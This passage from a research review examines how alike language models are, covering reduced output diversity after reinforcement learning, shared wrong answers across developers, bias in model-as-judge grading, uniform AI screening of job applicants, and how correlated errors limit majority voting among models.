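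The estimate of 1/8 is rough, since one success in eight attempts could be luck. But even if the true rate were 1%, pass@256 would be 92%, so the argument mostly holds.

To test it, Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with seven billion parameters for 20 passes through the data. On two hard benchmarks, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth pass and the last, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more problems that it had solved became unsolvable. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the hard benchmarks.

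This is good evidence that a falling average can hide gains on individual problems, but weaker evidence of wholly new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a problem that looks unsolvable may be one the model solves only rarely. Chen and colleagues analysed this sampling noise, but no finite number of failures can prove that the chance of success is zero. Raising a success rate from one in a million to one in ten is useful whether or not the solution counts as new.

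Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that gives most of the weight to problems the model has not yet solved in training. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the method reached a pass@256 of 63%, compared with 53% for the base model and 47% for a standard form of RLVR. Its lead over the base model is only three problems. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, the method scored about two points lower on pass@1 than the standard form.

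Very long training can also reduce accuracy. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports sudden drops in accuracy late in training for two model families and five versions of RLVR. Huang, Xu and Li define a strategy as a group of answers that training strengthens or weakens together. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that RLVR concentrates a model on one strategy, while good accuracy requires it to keep several. Their training method, Mesh Learning, prompts the model with different ways of solving a problem and stops any one from dominating training. It improved accuracy by up to 13 percentage points over other methods.

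### Questions with no right answer

Much of a model's variety may disappear before reinforcement learning starts. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) asked two open models, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, for random numbers, using 15 tasks, such as rolling a die, and 100 phrasings of each. The base models' answers depended heavily on the phrasing. One phrasing produced mostly sevens, for example, while another favoured ones. After supervised fine-tuning on example requests and answers, all the phrasings gave nearly the same mix of numbers. Later training mostly made the most common numbers in that mix even more common. Fine-tuning on several solutions per problem had the opposite effect in Zhou and Li's experiment, so the outcome seems to depend on how varied the examples are.

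People also ask language models for slogans, stories and ideas, where no single answer is right and variety is part of what they want. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 such requests from real conversations. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, sampled 50 answers per request from each model, and reported 25 of the models in detail. To compare answers, they used an embedding model, a separate network that converts texts into vectors and gives similar vectors to texts with related meanings. A similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.

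For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity to each other above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs of models. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models gave answers that formed two main clusters on a plot, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

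Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these similarities lack a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and often a length and tone. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of the original tests. Part of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, though a clear excess over this baseline remains. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* also warns that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

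Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the two clusters. They had a language model label what each metaphor in the original data compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90% of answers and weaving in 3%, and many rarer comparisons made up the rest. This corrects the claim of two clusters but hardly makes the models look more varied, since one dominant idea is less diverse than two equally common ones. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried with newer models.

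Better prompts helped somewhat. When the researchers asked for the style of a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea on each topic fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase could be due to chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) likewise reports that creative prompts made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models still fell within a common range.

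The river is also an ancient human metaphor, so people might often choose it too. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared models with people on other tasks, giving three standard creativity tests to 22 language models and 102 people. One test asks for unusual uses of an object such as a fork, and another asks for ten unrelated words. The statistical comparison used seven models from different companies. Individually, the models' answers were at least as original as people's, but answers from different models were much more alike than answers from different people. Asking the models to be more creative narrowed the gap only slightly.

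The test answers are lists of words and short phrases, so shared habits of style don't inflate the similarity. Some of the online participants may have used AI despite the researchers' checks, but this would probably have made the human answers more alike, so the true difference would be larger. The results come from 2024 models. Nobody has collected human answers to the *Artificial Hivemind* requests on a comparable scale. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but suspected that AI had written most of the answers.

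### Similar meaning in different words

Whether models count as similar also depends on which features of their answers one compares. In November 2026, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 features, from meaning and vocabulary to the use of lists. For each feature they calculated

normalised similarity = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within),

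where the three values of D are the average differences between random answers, between different models' answers to one request, and between one model's own answers to it. A score of 1 means that two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 means that they differ as much as random answers do.

| Feature | Normalised similarity |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embedding) | 0.91 |
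| Meaning, matched sentence by sentence | 0.81 |
| Use of lists | 0.70 |
| Length | 0.43 |
| Exact wording (BLEU, a measure of shared phrases) | 0.34 |
| Opening phrases | 0.12 |
| Closing phrases | 0.10 |

The models mostly gave similar content in different words, and each had its own way of starting and ending an answer. The top score looks more extreme than it is because the random answers come from different requests and so differ greatly in meaning, which is the weakness that Schaeffer and colleagues identified. In the underlying figures, the embedding distance was 0.176 between answers from different models and 0.101 between answers from the same model, a difference of about 70%. Qiu and colleagues use the scores only to rank the features.

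People also rated 90 pairs of answers. Their ratings of shared meaning correlated at 0.61 with the sentence-by-sentence measure but only 0.42 with overall embedding similarity. Embeddings were almost useless for judging similarity of form.

Whether models are becoming more alike depends on how similarity is measured. Between 2024 and 2026, the embedding distance between models from five families fell by 10%, but the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 10%. Differences between models grew on 14 of the 21 features where they changed significantly. Individual models became more repetitive, and the differences between a model's own answers shrank on 17 of the 22 features where they changed significantly. The models were mostly small, and their sizes and architectures varied from year to year, so the trends may not hold for the largest systems.

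To see where the differences come from, Qiu and colleagues followed OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 through post-training. Distinctive openings and formatting became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning. The next stage, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others, brought the two models' answers closer in meaning, reducing their embedding distance from 0.25 to 0.17. RLVR reduced the distance only slightly, to 0.16, while the answers' openings and closings grew more different. Someone who compares answers from several models by eye may therefore overestimate how independent their content is.

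## Wrong answers shared by language models from different companies

Language models from different companies give similar answers to open-ended requests, where no answer is wrong. Test questions with known answers allow a stricter comparison, because researchers can compare only the mistakes. Kim and colleagues made this comparison using three large sets of answers. The first contained 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, and came from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. The second came from HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard that includes commercial models, and covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions.

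On Hugging Face, two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random guessing. On HELM, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random guessing would predict. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models, but agreement this close suggests an undisclosed one.

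For the CVs, an error is the difference between a model's rating and a human's. These errors correlated at about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because if a person rates a CV too harshly, every model's rating of it looks too generous.

### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to predict a pair's error agreement from the properties of its two models. Coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to the predicted agreement on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. For the CV ratings, the effect of a shared company was too small to distinguish from chance. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only set with architecture information.

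Accuracy was also associated with error agreement, even between models with nothing obvious in common. The table shows the error agreement that the published coefficients predict for two models from different companies. "Strong" means one standard deviation above average accuracy, and "weak" means one below.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 45% | 74% |
| One strong, one weak | 38% | 58% |
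| Both weak | 39% | 52% |

The effect is large on HELM and modest on Hugging Face. The regression explains 61% of the variation between pairs on HELM and 34% on Hugging Face. Its margins of error are probably too narrow, because it treats 60,726 pairs as independent observations although they come from only 349 models.

### What CAPA adds to error consistency

Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. Error consistency counts any two wrong answers as agreement and ignores confidence. CAPA instead starts from the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If the models give option o the probabilities p₁(o) and p₂(o), then

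observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o).

The chance level comes from two imaginary independent models. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the real models give to the correct option. The imaginary models give it the same probability on every question and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. With k options, they agree on the correct one with probability a₁a₂ and on any particular wrong one with probability (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)². There are k − 1 wrong options, so

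expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models answer 1,000 four-option questions with complete confidence. Each gets 700 right, and both are wrong on 200 of the questions. Their error consistency is 0.52 whatever wrong answers they give. Their CAPA is 0.58 if they give the same wrong answer on all 200 questions and 0.17 if they never do.

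Because CAPA uses the models' probabilities, it can rise just because models become more confident. A model that gives the correct option 70% on every question and each of the three wrong ones 10% has a CAPA of 0 when compared with an exact copy of itself, because the observed and expected agreement are both 0.52. Two copies of a model that is always certain, and sometimes wrong, have a CAPA of 1.

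Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Average similarity, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy overall and within individual subjects, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The models' growing confidence may account for some of the rise, but other similarity measures showed consistent trends. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

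### Errors in forecasting

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examines shared errors outside multiple-choice tests. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all since settled. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Some answers may have been in the training data, so Spiro recalculated the correlations without 154 questions on which all three models were right with extreme confidence. The average correlation went from 0.77 to 0.78.

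Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise". The correlations do not support so strong a claim, because even unrelated forecasts can have highly correlated errors. Each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both forecasters. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question without reading it therefore have an error correlation of 1. If half the questions end in yes, and two models give unrelated random forecasts with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the correlation is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.80. The three models did better than random forecasts, so they had information about the outcomes, but their correlation alone doesn't show how much of their error comes from shared mistakes and how much from events that were hard to foresee.

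### Tempting wrong answers

The chance levels for error agreement and CAPA have a related problem, because they assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, gave GPT-4o nine questions from a reading test without the passages. The model answered each question 1,200 times, with the three options in random order. On three of the nine questions, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. It still strongly favored some options over others when Bradley also removed the questions.

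Shared preferences of this kind can produce a lot of agreement. Suppose the three wrong options on a question receive 75%, 15% and 10% of the wrong answers. Two unrelated models that both answer incorrectly then agree with probability 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10², or about 60%, which is the average on HELM.

Tempting wrong options could also explain why stronger models agree more. A stronger model can rule out the absurd options, which leaves it with the same few plausible ones as other strong models. *ADAGE* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test about proverbs whose wrong options range from near matches to unrelated ones. Google's smallest Gemma 3 model chose among the wrong options about equally, as if guessing. The 27-billion-parameter version chose near matches 16 percentage points more often than unrelated options.

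Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with a baseline that allows for this. Garg also worked on the 2025 study. They treat every option as a separate item that a model must correctly accept or reject, so a tempting wrong option is a difficult item. Model j handles item i correctly with probability

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how strongly ability affects success on it, and Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. They subtract this prediction from each actual result and correlate what is left between models. On HELM, most of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, the correlations shrank but did not vanish.

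The new baseline can also hide shared mistakes, because it estimates difficulty from the same models. If all of them share a misconception, the affected questions look hard. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess correlation when they analysed only OpenAI's models, but it appeared once they added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. The HELM result could therefore mean that the models are independent apart from difficulty, or that they are too alike for the method to detect what they share. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that matched their developers and families better than their accuracy or strengths in particular subjects, which is better evidence of a common origin.

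In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the mistakes of the other 36 models as a baseline to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were. They also compressed the two models' responses to 100 unrelated prompts to measure how much structure they had in common, since texts with similar patterns take less space when compressed together than separately. They removed the effect of length and character frequencies from this measure. On all ten benchmarks, pairs whose responses had less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers, after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average partial correlation was only −0.22, but it shows that some shared errors depend on which two models are compared and not just on the question.

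### Faulty answer keys and leaked questions

Models can also share an answer that is marked wrong but is actually correct. Bradley examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, the source of the Hugging Face questions. All 37 missed the same 160 questions. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same answer. For six of those seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers these cases exceptional because most of the 160 questions had only one correct answer, and the key listed it.

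Even a few faulty answer keys can make strong models look more alike, because strong models make fewer real mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 questions have a faulty key, that any two models give the same answer to all 20, and that they agree on half of their real joint errors. Two weak models that miss the same 400 questions, including the 20, agree on 52.5% of them. Two strong models that miss the same 100, also including the 20, agree on 60%.

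Error consistency and CAPA both count agreement on correct answers, so leaked test questions that both models have memorised can inflate them. If two models have memorised the same 500 of 1,000 questions and independently get 60% of the rest right, each has 80% accuracy. Their error consistency is 0.25, although they have nothing in common apart from the leak. Error agreement ignores questions that either model gets right, so memorised correct answers do not inflate it. Bradley likewise argues that a leak is unlikely to explain a strong preference for a wrong answer.

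Except where the answer key is wrong, the joint failures are real despite these objections. A vote among models fails on a question that most of them miss, whether they miss it because of a tempting option or common training data. The objections also do not explain the higher agreement within companies and model families, since tempting options and faulty keys affect models from every company. It is much less certain that models from different companies share blind spots beyond what the difficulty of the questions explains. The correction on HELM removed most of the evidence for this, while the results from Hugging Face and from Tieman and Markou support a smaller effect.

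### Whether stronger models err more alike

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in generated code, where stronger models had more distinct failures. Part of the conflict comes from how the studies measure similarity. Kim and colleagues also calculated how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions that at least one of them misses. This figure is more useful to someone who compares two models' answers to find errors, because it is the share of questions with an error on which comparing answers would miss the error. On Hugging Face, the coefficients predict 26% for both a pair of strong models and a pair of weak ones, so the trend with accuracy disappears. On HELM the trend remains, with 32% for the strong pair and 23% for the weak pair.

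The measure in the code study can make strong models look distinct. For a problem with T tests, its co-failure score equals the correlation between two programs' failures times √(T − 1). Gorbett and colleagues give the upper limit of such a correlation when one failure rate, p₁, is lower than the other, p₂:

highest correlation = p₁(1 − p₂) / √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ).

Suppose a strong model's program fails one of ten tests, and a weak model's program fails that test and four others. The correlation between their failures is 0.33 and the score is 1, although the weak program fails every test the strong one fails. Two programs that fail only the same single test score 3. If strong models' programs fail fewer tests, they will score low against weaker models' programs even when the weaker programs also fail every test the strong ones fail.

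The choice of pairs matters for the same reason. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, while Nogueira and colleagues averaged each model's results over all its pairings, so a strong model was mostly paired with weaker ones. Even the two models with the least correlated failures differed in accuracy, since 80% of GPT-OSS's programs passed every test and only 45% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's did.

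The tasks also differ. A multiple-choice question gives a strong model only a few plausible wrong answers, whereas a program can be wrong in many ways. Weak models also often share crude mistakes that strong ones avoid. Each finding could therefore be correct for its own task. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to test the same models on both tasks, compare only models of similar strength and use one measure throughout.

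Evidence from newer models is also mixed. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scores deviations in models' responses on 62 tasks. The deviations of the two best models, from the Claude and Gemini families, had a correlation of only 0.12, compared with an average correlation of 0.90 among the weaker models. This supports the view that strong models differ more, but the evidence comes from only one pair of strong models.

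*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. GPT-4.1 and the two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than their general answer preferences would predict. For Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three, agreement was 50% compared with an expected 27%, but with only 12 questions available, the difference could be due to chance. The expected figure is also close to the rate for random guessing, so it probably doesn't account for some wrong options being more tempting than others.

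Chen found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the overlap between pairs of models predicted about half as many. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5, still failed together. These figures measure joint failure, not identical answers. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The available results for frontier models do not establish a general trend in either direction.

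Choosing models from different families gives little protection against shared errors by itself. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a particular pair's errors would be better than relying on its models' origins.

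### Models that judge other models

Developers often use one language model to grade another because human graders are slow and expensive. Shared errors distort the grades. Kim and colleagues let a model act as judge by comparing other models' answers with its own. The judge then accepts a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake, and rejects a right answer if it is wrong itself. The difference between judged and true accuracy is therefore

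inflation = share of questions with the same wrong answer − share that only the graded model gets right.

Suppose a judge with 80% accuracy grades a model with 60% accuracy by accepting answers that match its own. Both are right on 55% of questions, both are wrong on 15%, and only the graded model is right on 5%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the judge accepts wrong answers on 9% of all questions and rejects right answers on 5%, so the model appears to have 64% accuracy. If they give the same wrong answer on only a third of the questions they both get wrong, the judge's two kinds of error cancel and the measured accuracy is correct. On HELM, judges generally overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

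Goel and colleagues studied a more realistic arrangement, in which nine models judged whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct, without seeing an answer key. The 39 models also answered the same 8,707 questions in multiple-choice form, which the researchers used to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge (CAPA). Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had a multiple-choice accuracy of 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had 51%. The correlation between a model's grade and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84 across all judges. Much of this reflects accuracy, since accurate models resemble capable judges. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, so choosing a judge from another company does not remove the bias if the two models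 still make similar mistakes.

Similarity also limits how much one model can learn from another. In a further experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that could already do the task. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 when the researchers adjusted for the gap in accuracy.

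Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They give two models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes, this exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset. The check cannot detect an error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

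### The same screening at every firm

Kim and colleagues used the CV ratings to simulate what happens when many employers rely on language models. In one simulation, up to 20 firms advertise the same job, and each interviews the quarter of applicants that its model rates highest. If 20 firms chose independently and at random, they would all reject a given applicant with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If all firms used the same model with the same instructions, they would reject the same 75%.

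The 0.3% figure is a poor standard for fairness, because it describes firms that ignore whether applicants are suitable. Even careful recruiters working independently would all reject some of the same people. The simulation shows that using models from several companies leaves far more people without an interview than independent choices would, but it doesn't show how many of those people a good recruiter would have interviewed.

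It also leaves out what happens after the interviews. In 2024, Peng and Garg argued that when the number of jobs is fixed, uniform screening does not change how many people are hired, and that it can benefit applicants on average. Applicants whom every firm ranks highly receive many offers and can choose among them. Kim and colleagues tested this with 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each. Thirty people were hired whichever models the firms used, and those hired got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model.

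If all 30 firms rank the applicants identically, the top applicant gets their favourite job, the next chooses from the remaining 29, and so on. If applicants' preferences are random, someone choosing among m remaining jobs gets one that ranks, on average, 31/(m + 1) in their order of preference. The average rank across all 30 people hired is about 3, compared with 15.5 if jobs were assigned at random.

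Uniform screening also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to be hired as someone who applied to one when all firms shared one model, but about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random. Employers also did worse with a single shared model, because it was less likely to place the applicants whom people had rated highest. They did best when each used the latest model from a different company, even though these models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

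*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) extends the defence of letting firms screen applicants with the same model. A biased shared model could shut a whole social group out of jobs, but this can also happen when firms use different models, even if no model ranks the group's members last. Which is riskier depends on what one assumes about the models' biases. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect when one model determines every outcome.

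Their argument is persuasive when the number of jobs is fixed, but it does not apply to decisions where everyone above a set score succeeds. Hedden and Raghavan accept that varied models would let more people through in that case, but object that in hiring this assumes extra jobs. A lender with no fixed number of loans to give might be a better example. The benefit to applicants is also an average over those who are hired, and someone the shared model underrates may be rejected each time they apply.

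Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of information a stronger objection to uniform screening, because several equally good models can correct some of one another's mistakes. Firms could recover this benefit by all using one ensemble of the different models, which they argue would do at least as well as separate models and often better. They leave open whether firms could arrange this in practice.

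## Voting among language models and choosing the voters

An ensemble of language models can do worse than its best member. In October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.5% correctly and the weakest model 57.7%. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may overstate agreement if it includes questions that only one model missed.

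Shared errors explain the vote's poor result. If the 15 models had failed independently, the vote would have been right on about 98% of the questions. But it still beat 11 of the models, and its accuracy was almost ten percentage points above their average, so someone who didn't know which model was best could reasonably have used it. Manrique and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that majority voting does not help.

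### What a group contains and what a vote can extract

The 98.4% is the group's coverage, the share of questions on which at least one member is right. Manrique and colleagues take it as a sign that the models collectively know the answers, but 15 people guessing at random among four options would have a coverage of 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%. High coverage is useful when a program can pick out the correct answer, as with code that has to pass tests, but no such program exists for most legal questions.

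A vote selects the correct answer only if that answer gets more votes than any wrong one. Suppose six of 15 models know the answer to a question with four options. If the other nine split evenly among the three wrong options, the correct answer wins by six votes to three. If eight of those nine choose the same wrong option, the correct answer loses by eight votes to six, even though just as many models know it.

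Choosing better voters may not add much either. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical questions in September 2026. A vote of all twelve scored 88.0%, about the same as the best single model (88.3%), and cost ten times as much. The best of all possible committees, picked with hindsight, had four members and scored 89.4%, at three times the cost of the best model. That committee missed 10.6% of the questions, but all twelve models failed on only 3.5%, so at least one model was right on most of the questions the committee missed.

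*SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar result for small models that judge whether answers are correct. The most accurate of the ten possible three-judge juries drawn from the five best judges beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. Kohli tried giving better judges on a panel more weight, and also tried a method that estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would achieve.

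### Why the error levels off above zero

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated how far voting can reduce error when models are correlated. They consider true-or-false questions and give each model a score on each question:

Z = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ.

A model's score on a question combines U, which is how easy the question is for all the models, and ξ, which is that model's own luck on it. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model answers wrongly if its score falls below a threshold t, set to give the model's overall error rate. The correlation ρ determines how much of the score the models share. Models fail independently when ρ = 0, and equally accurate models always fail together when ρ = 1.

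As more models join, their individual luck averages out. The vote is then wrong on exactly those questions that more than half of all such models would miss. Because ξ is as likely to be positive as negative, these are the questions where √ρ U is below t. If each model has an error rate e, the error of the vote approaches

Φ(t / √ρ), where t = Φ⁻¹(e).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normal random number is below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation. For models with 20% error each, the formula gives these limits:

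| Correlation between scores (ρ) | Error with unlimited models |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% |
| 0.55 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 19% |

Turkmen and colleagues estimated that the underlying scores of twelve models had an average correlation of 0.55 on medical questions and 0.90 on judging whether film reviews were positive. When each model errs 20% of the time, a score correlation of 0.55 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.33 between the errors themselves. Even this moderate correlation leaves nearly two thirds of the original error, however many models vote.

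Under these assumptions, no other way of combining the answers can go below the limit. As in Eckhardt and Lee's theory of independently written programs, this is because voting helps on questions that most models get right and hurts on the rest. But the formula assumes that all models are equally accurate and equally correlated. In practice, adding a model that is less correlated with the others can still lower the error.

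### Choosing members by the information they add

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models failed independently, the best group of a given size would consist of the most accurate ones. For correlated models, they propose starting with the most accurate model and adding others one at a time. Each addition is the model whose answers provide the most information about the correct answers beyond what the chosen models' answers already provide. This rule may therefore skip the second most accurate model.

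On the medical questions, the selection method chose GPT-5-chat (83.1% accuracy) and GPT-4.1 (82.2%), then Qwen3-235B (77.4%). It left out GPT-4o, which was about 80% accurate but made many of the same mistakes as the two OpenAI models already in the group. Error correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 among OpenAI's models and 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different families.

The five models chosen by this rule had a combined error of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. GPT-5-chat alone had an error of about 16.9%, so adding four more strong models didn't reduce the error when they were selected by accuracy, and reduced it by only about half a percentage point when they were selected by the rule. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, six selected models had a combined error of 14.1%, compared with 15.0% for the best single model.

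A rule that rewarded accuracy but penalised similar answers worked less well. It added Llama 3.1 8B, which had 66.0% accuracy, as the second member, and the group's error levelled off at around 17.3%, worse than GPT-5-chat alone. Two accurate models give similar answers largely because both are right, so penalising all similarity favours weak models.

The groups can also become too large for the method. Turkmen and colleagues combine the answers by looking up which label was usually correct for each pattern of true and false answers. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns, many of which never appear in the data used to build the lookup table. With all thirteen models, the error on MMLU rose to 17.1%.

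### Compression distance between responses

Measuring the information each model adds requires questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou propose choosing models without such questions, based on the structure of the models' responses to unrelated prompts. They use the term "process diversity" for differences in how models produce text rather than in what the text means.

They compared the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts using a file compressor, a program that shortens text by exploiting its regularities. Let C(x) be the compressed length of text x, and let xy be x followed by y. The compression distance is

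(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

A toy compressor might replace a repeated pattern with a number and one copy of the pattern. It shortens "abcabcabc" to "3abc" and "abcabcabcabc" to "4abc", each four characters long. The two texts joined together shorten to "7abc", also four characters, so their distance is (4 − 4)/4 = 0. If the second text is instead "cbacbacbacba", it shortens to "4cba", and the joined text shortens to "3abc4cba". This has eight characters, so the distance is (8 − 4)/4 = 1. Both versions of the second text have the same length and the same letters, so the difference in distance comes from the order of the letters.

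In real responses, the distance also depends on length and on which characters appear. To remove these effects, Tieman and Markou shuffled the characters (strictly, the bytes) of every response 20 times and measured the distances again. For each prompt, they fitted a line that predicts the real distance from the shuffled one. A pair's score is its real distance minus the predicted distance, averaged over the prompts. In the toy example, both pairs have the same average distance after shuffling. If the line predicts 0.6 for that value, their scores are −0.6 and 0.4.

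The correction also changes comparisons between real models. The distance between IBM's Granite and the Hermes model was 0.675, nearly the same as the 0.678 between GPT-5.6 and Grok. After the correction, Granite and Hermes were closer than their characters and length would predict (−0.047), while GPT-5.6 and Grok were slightly further apart than predicted (0.013).

Higher scores went with fewer shared wrong answers on all ten benchmark families, but the link is modest, and on six of them it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The average partial correlation was −0.216, which accounts for about 5% of the variation left after adjusting for accuracy and meaning. It shrank to −0.128 and −0.106 when the researchers measured meaning with two stronger embedding models. But when they removed each model's general tendencies and kept only what was specific to a pair, the correlation was between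 −0.25 and −0.28 with all three embedding models. This is better evidence that the score captures a relation between two models rather than some models' unusual writing.

The researchers also used the scores to choose groups. From the 501,942 possible groups of five, they took the 200 whose responses differed most and compared them with other groups of similar accuracy. A group gave an answer only if at least three members agreed on it.

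| Result per 100 questions | Chosen groups | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong answer | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority (calculated) | 16.2 | 15.7 |

The chosen groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of five. About two thirds of the reduction came from more correct answers and the rest from more questions without a majority. When four of the five members had to agree, the chosen groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered. The comparison did not include single models, so a strong one might still have done better than either kind of group.

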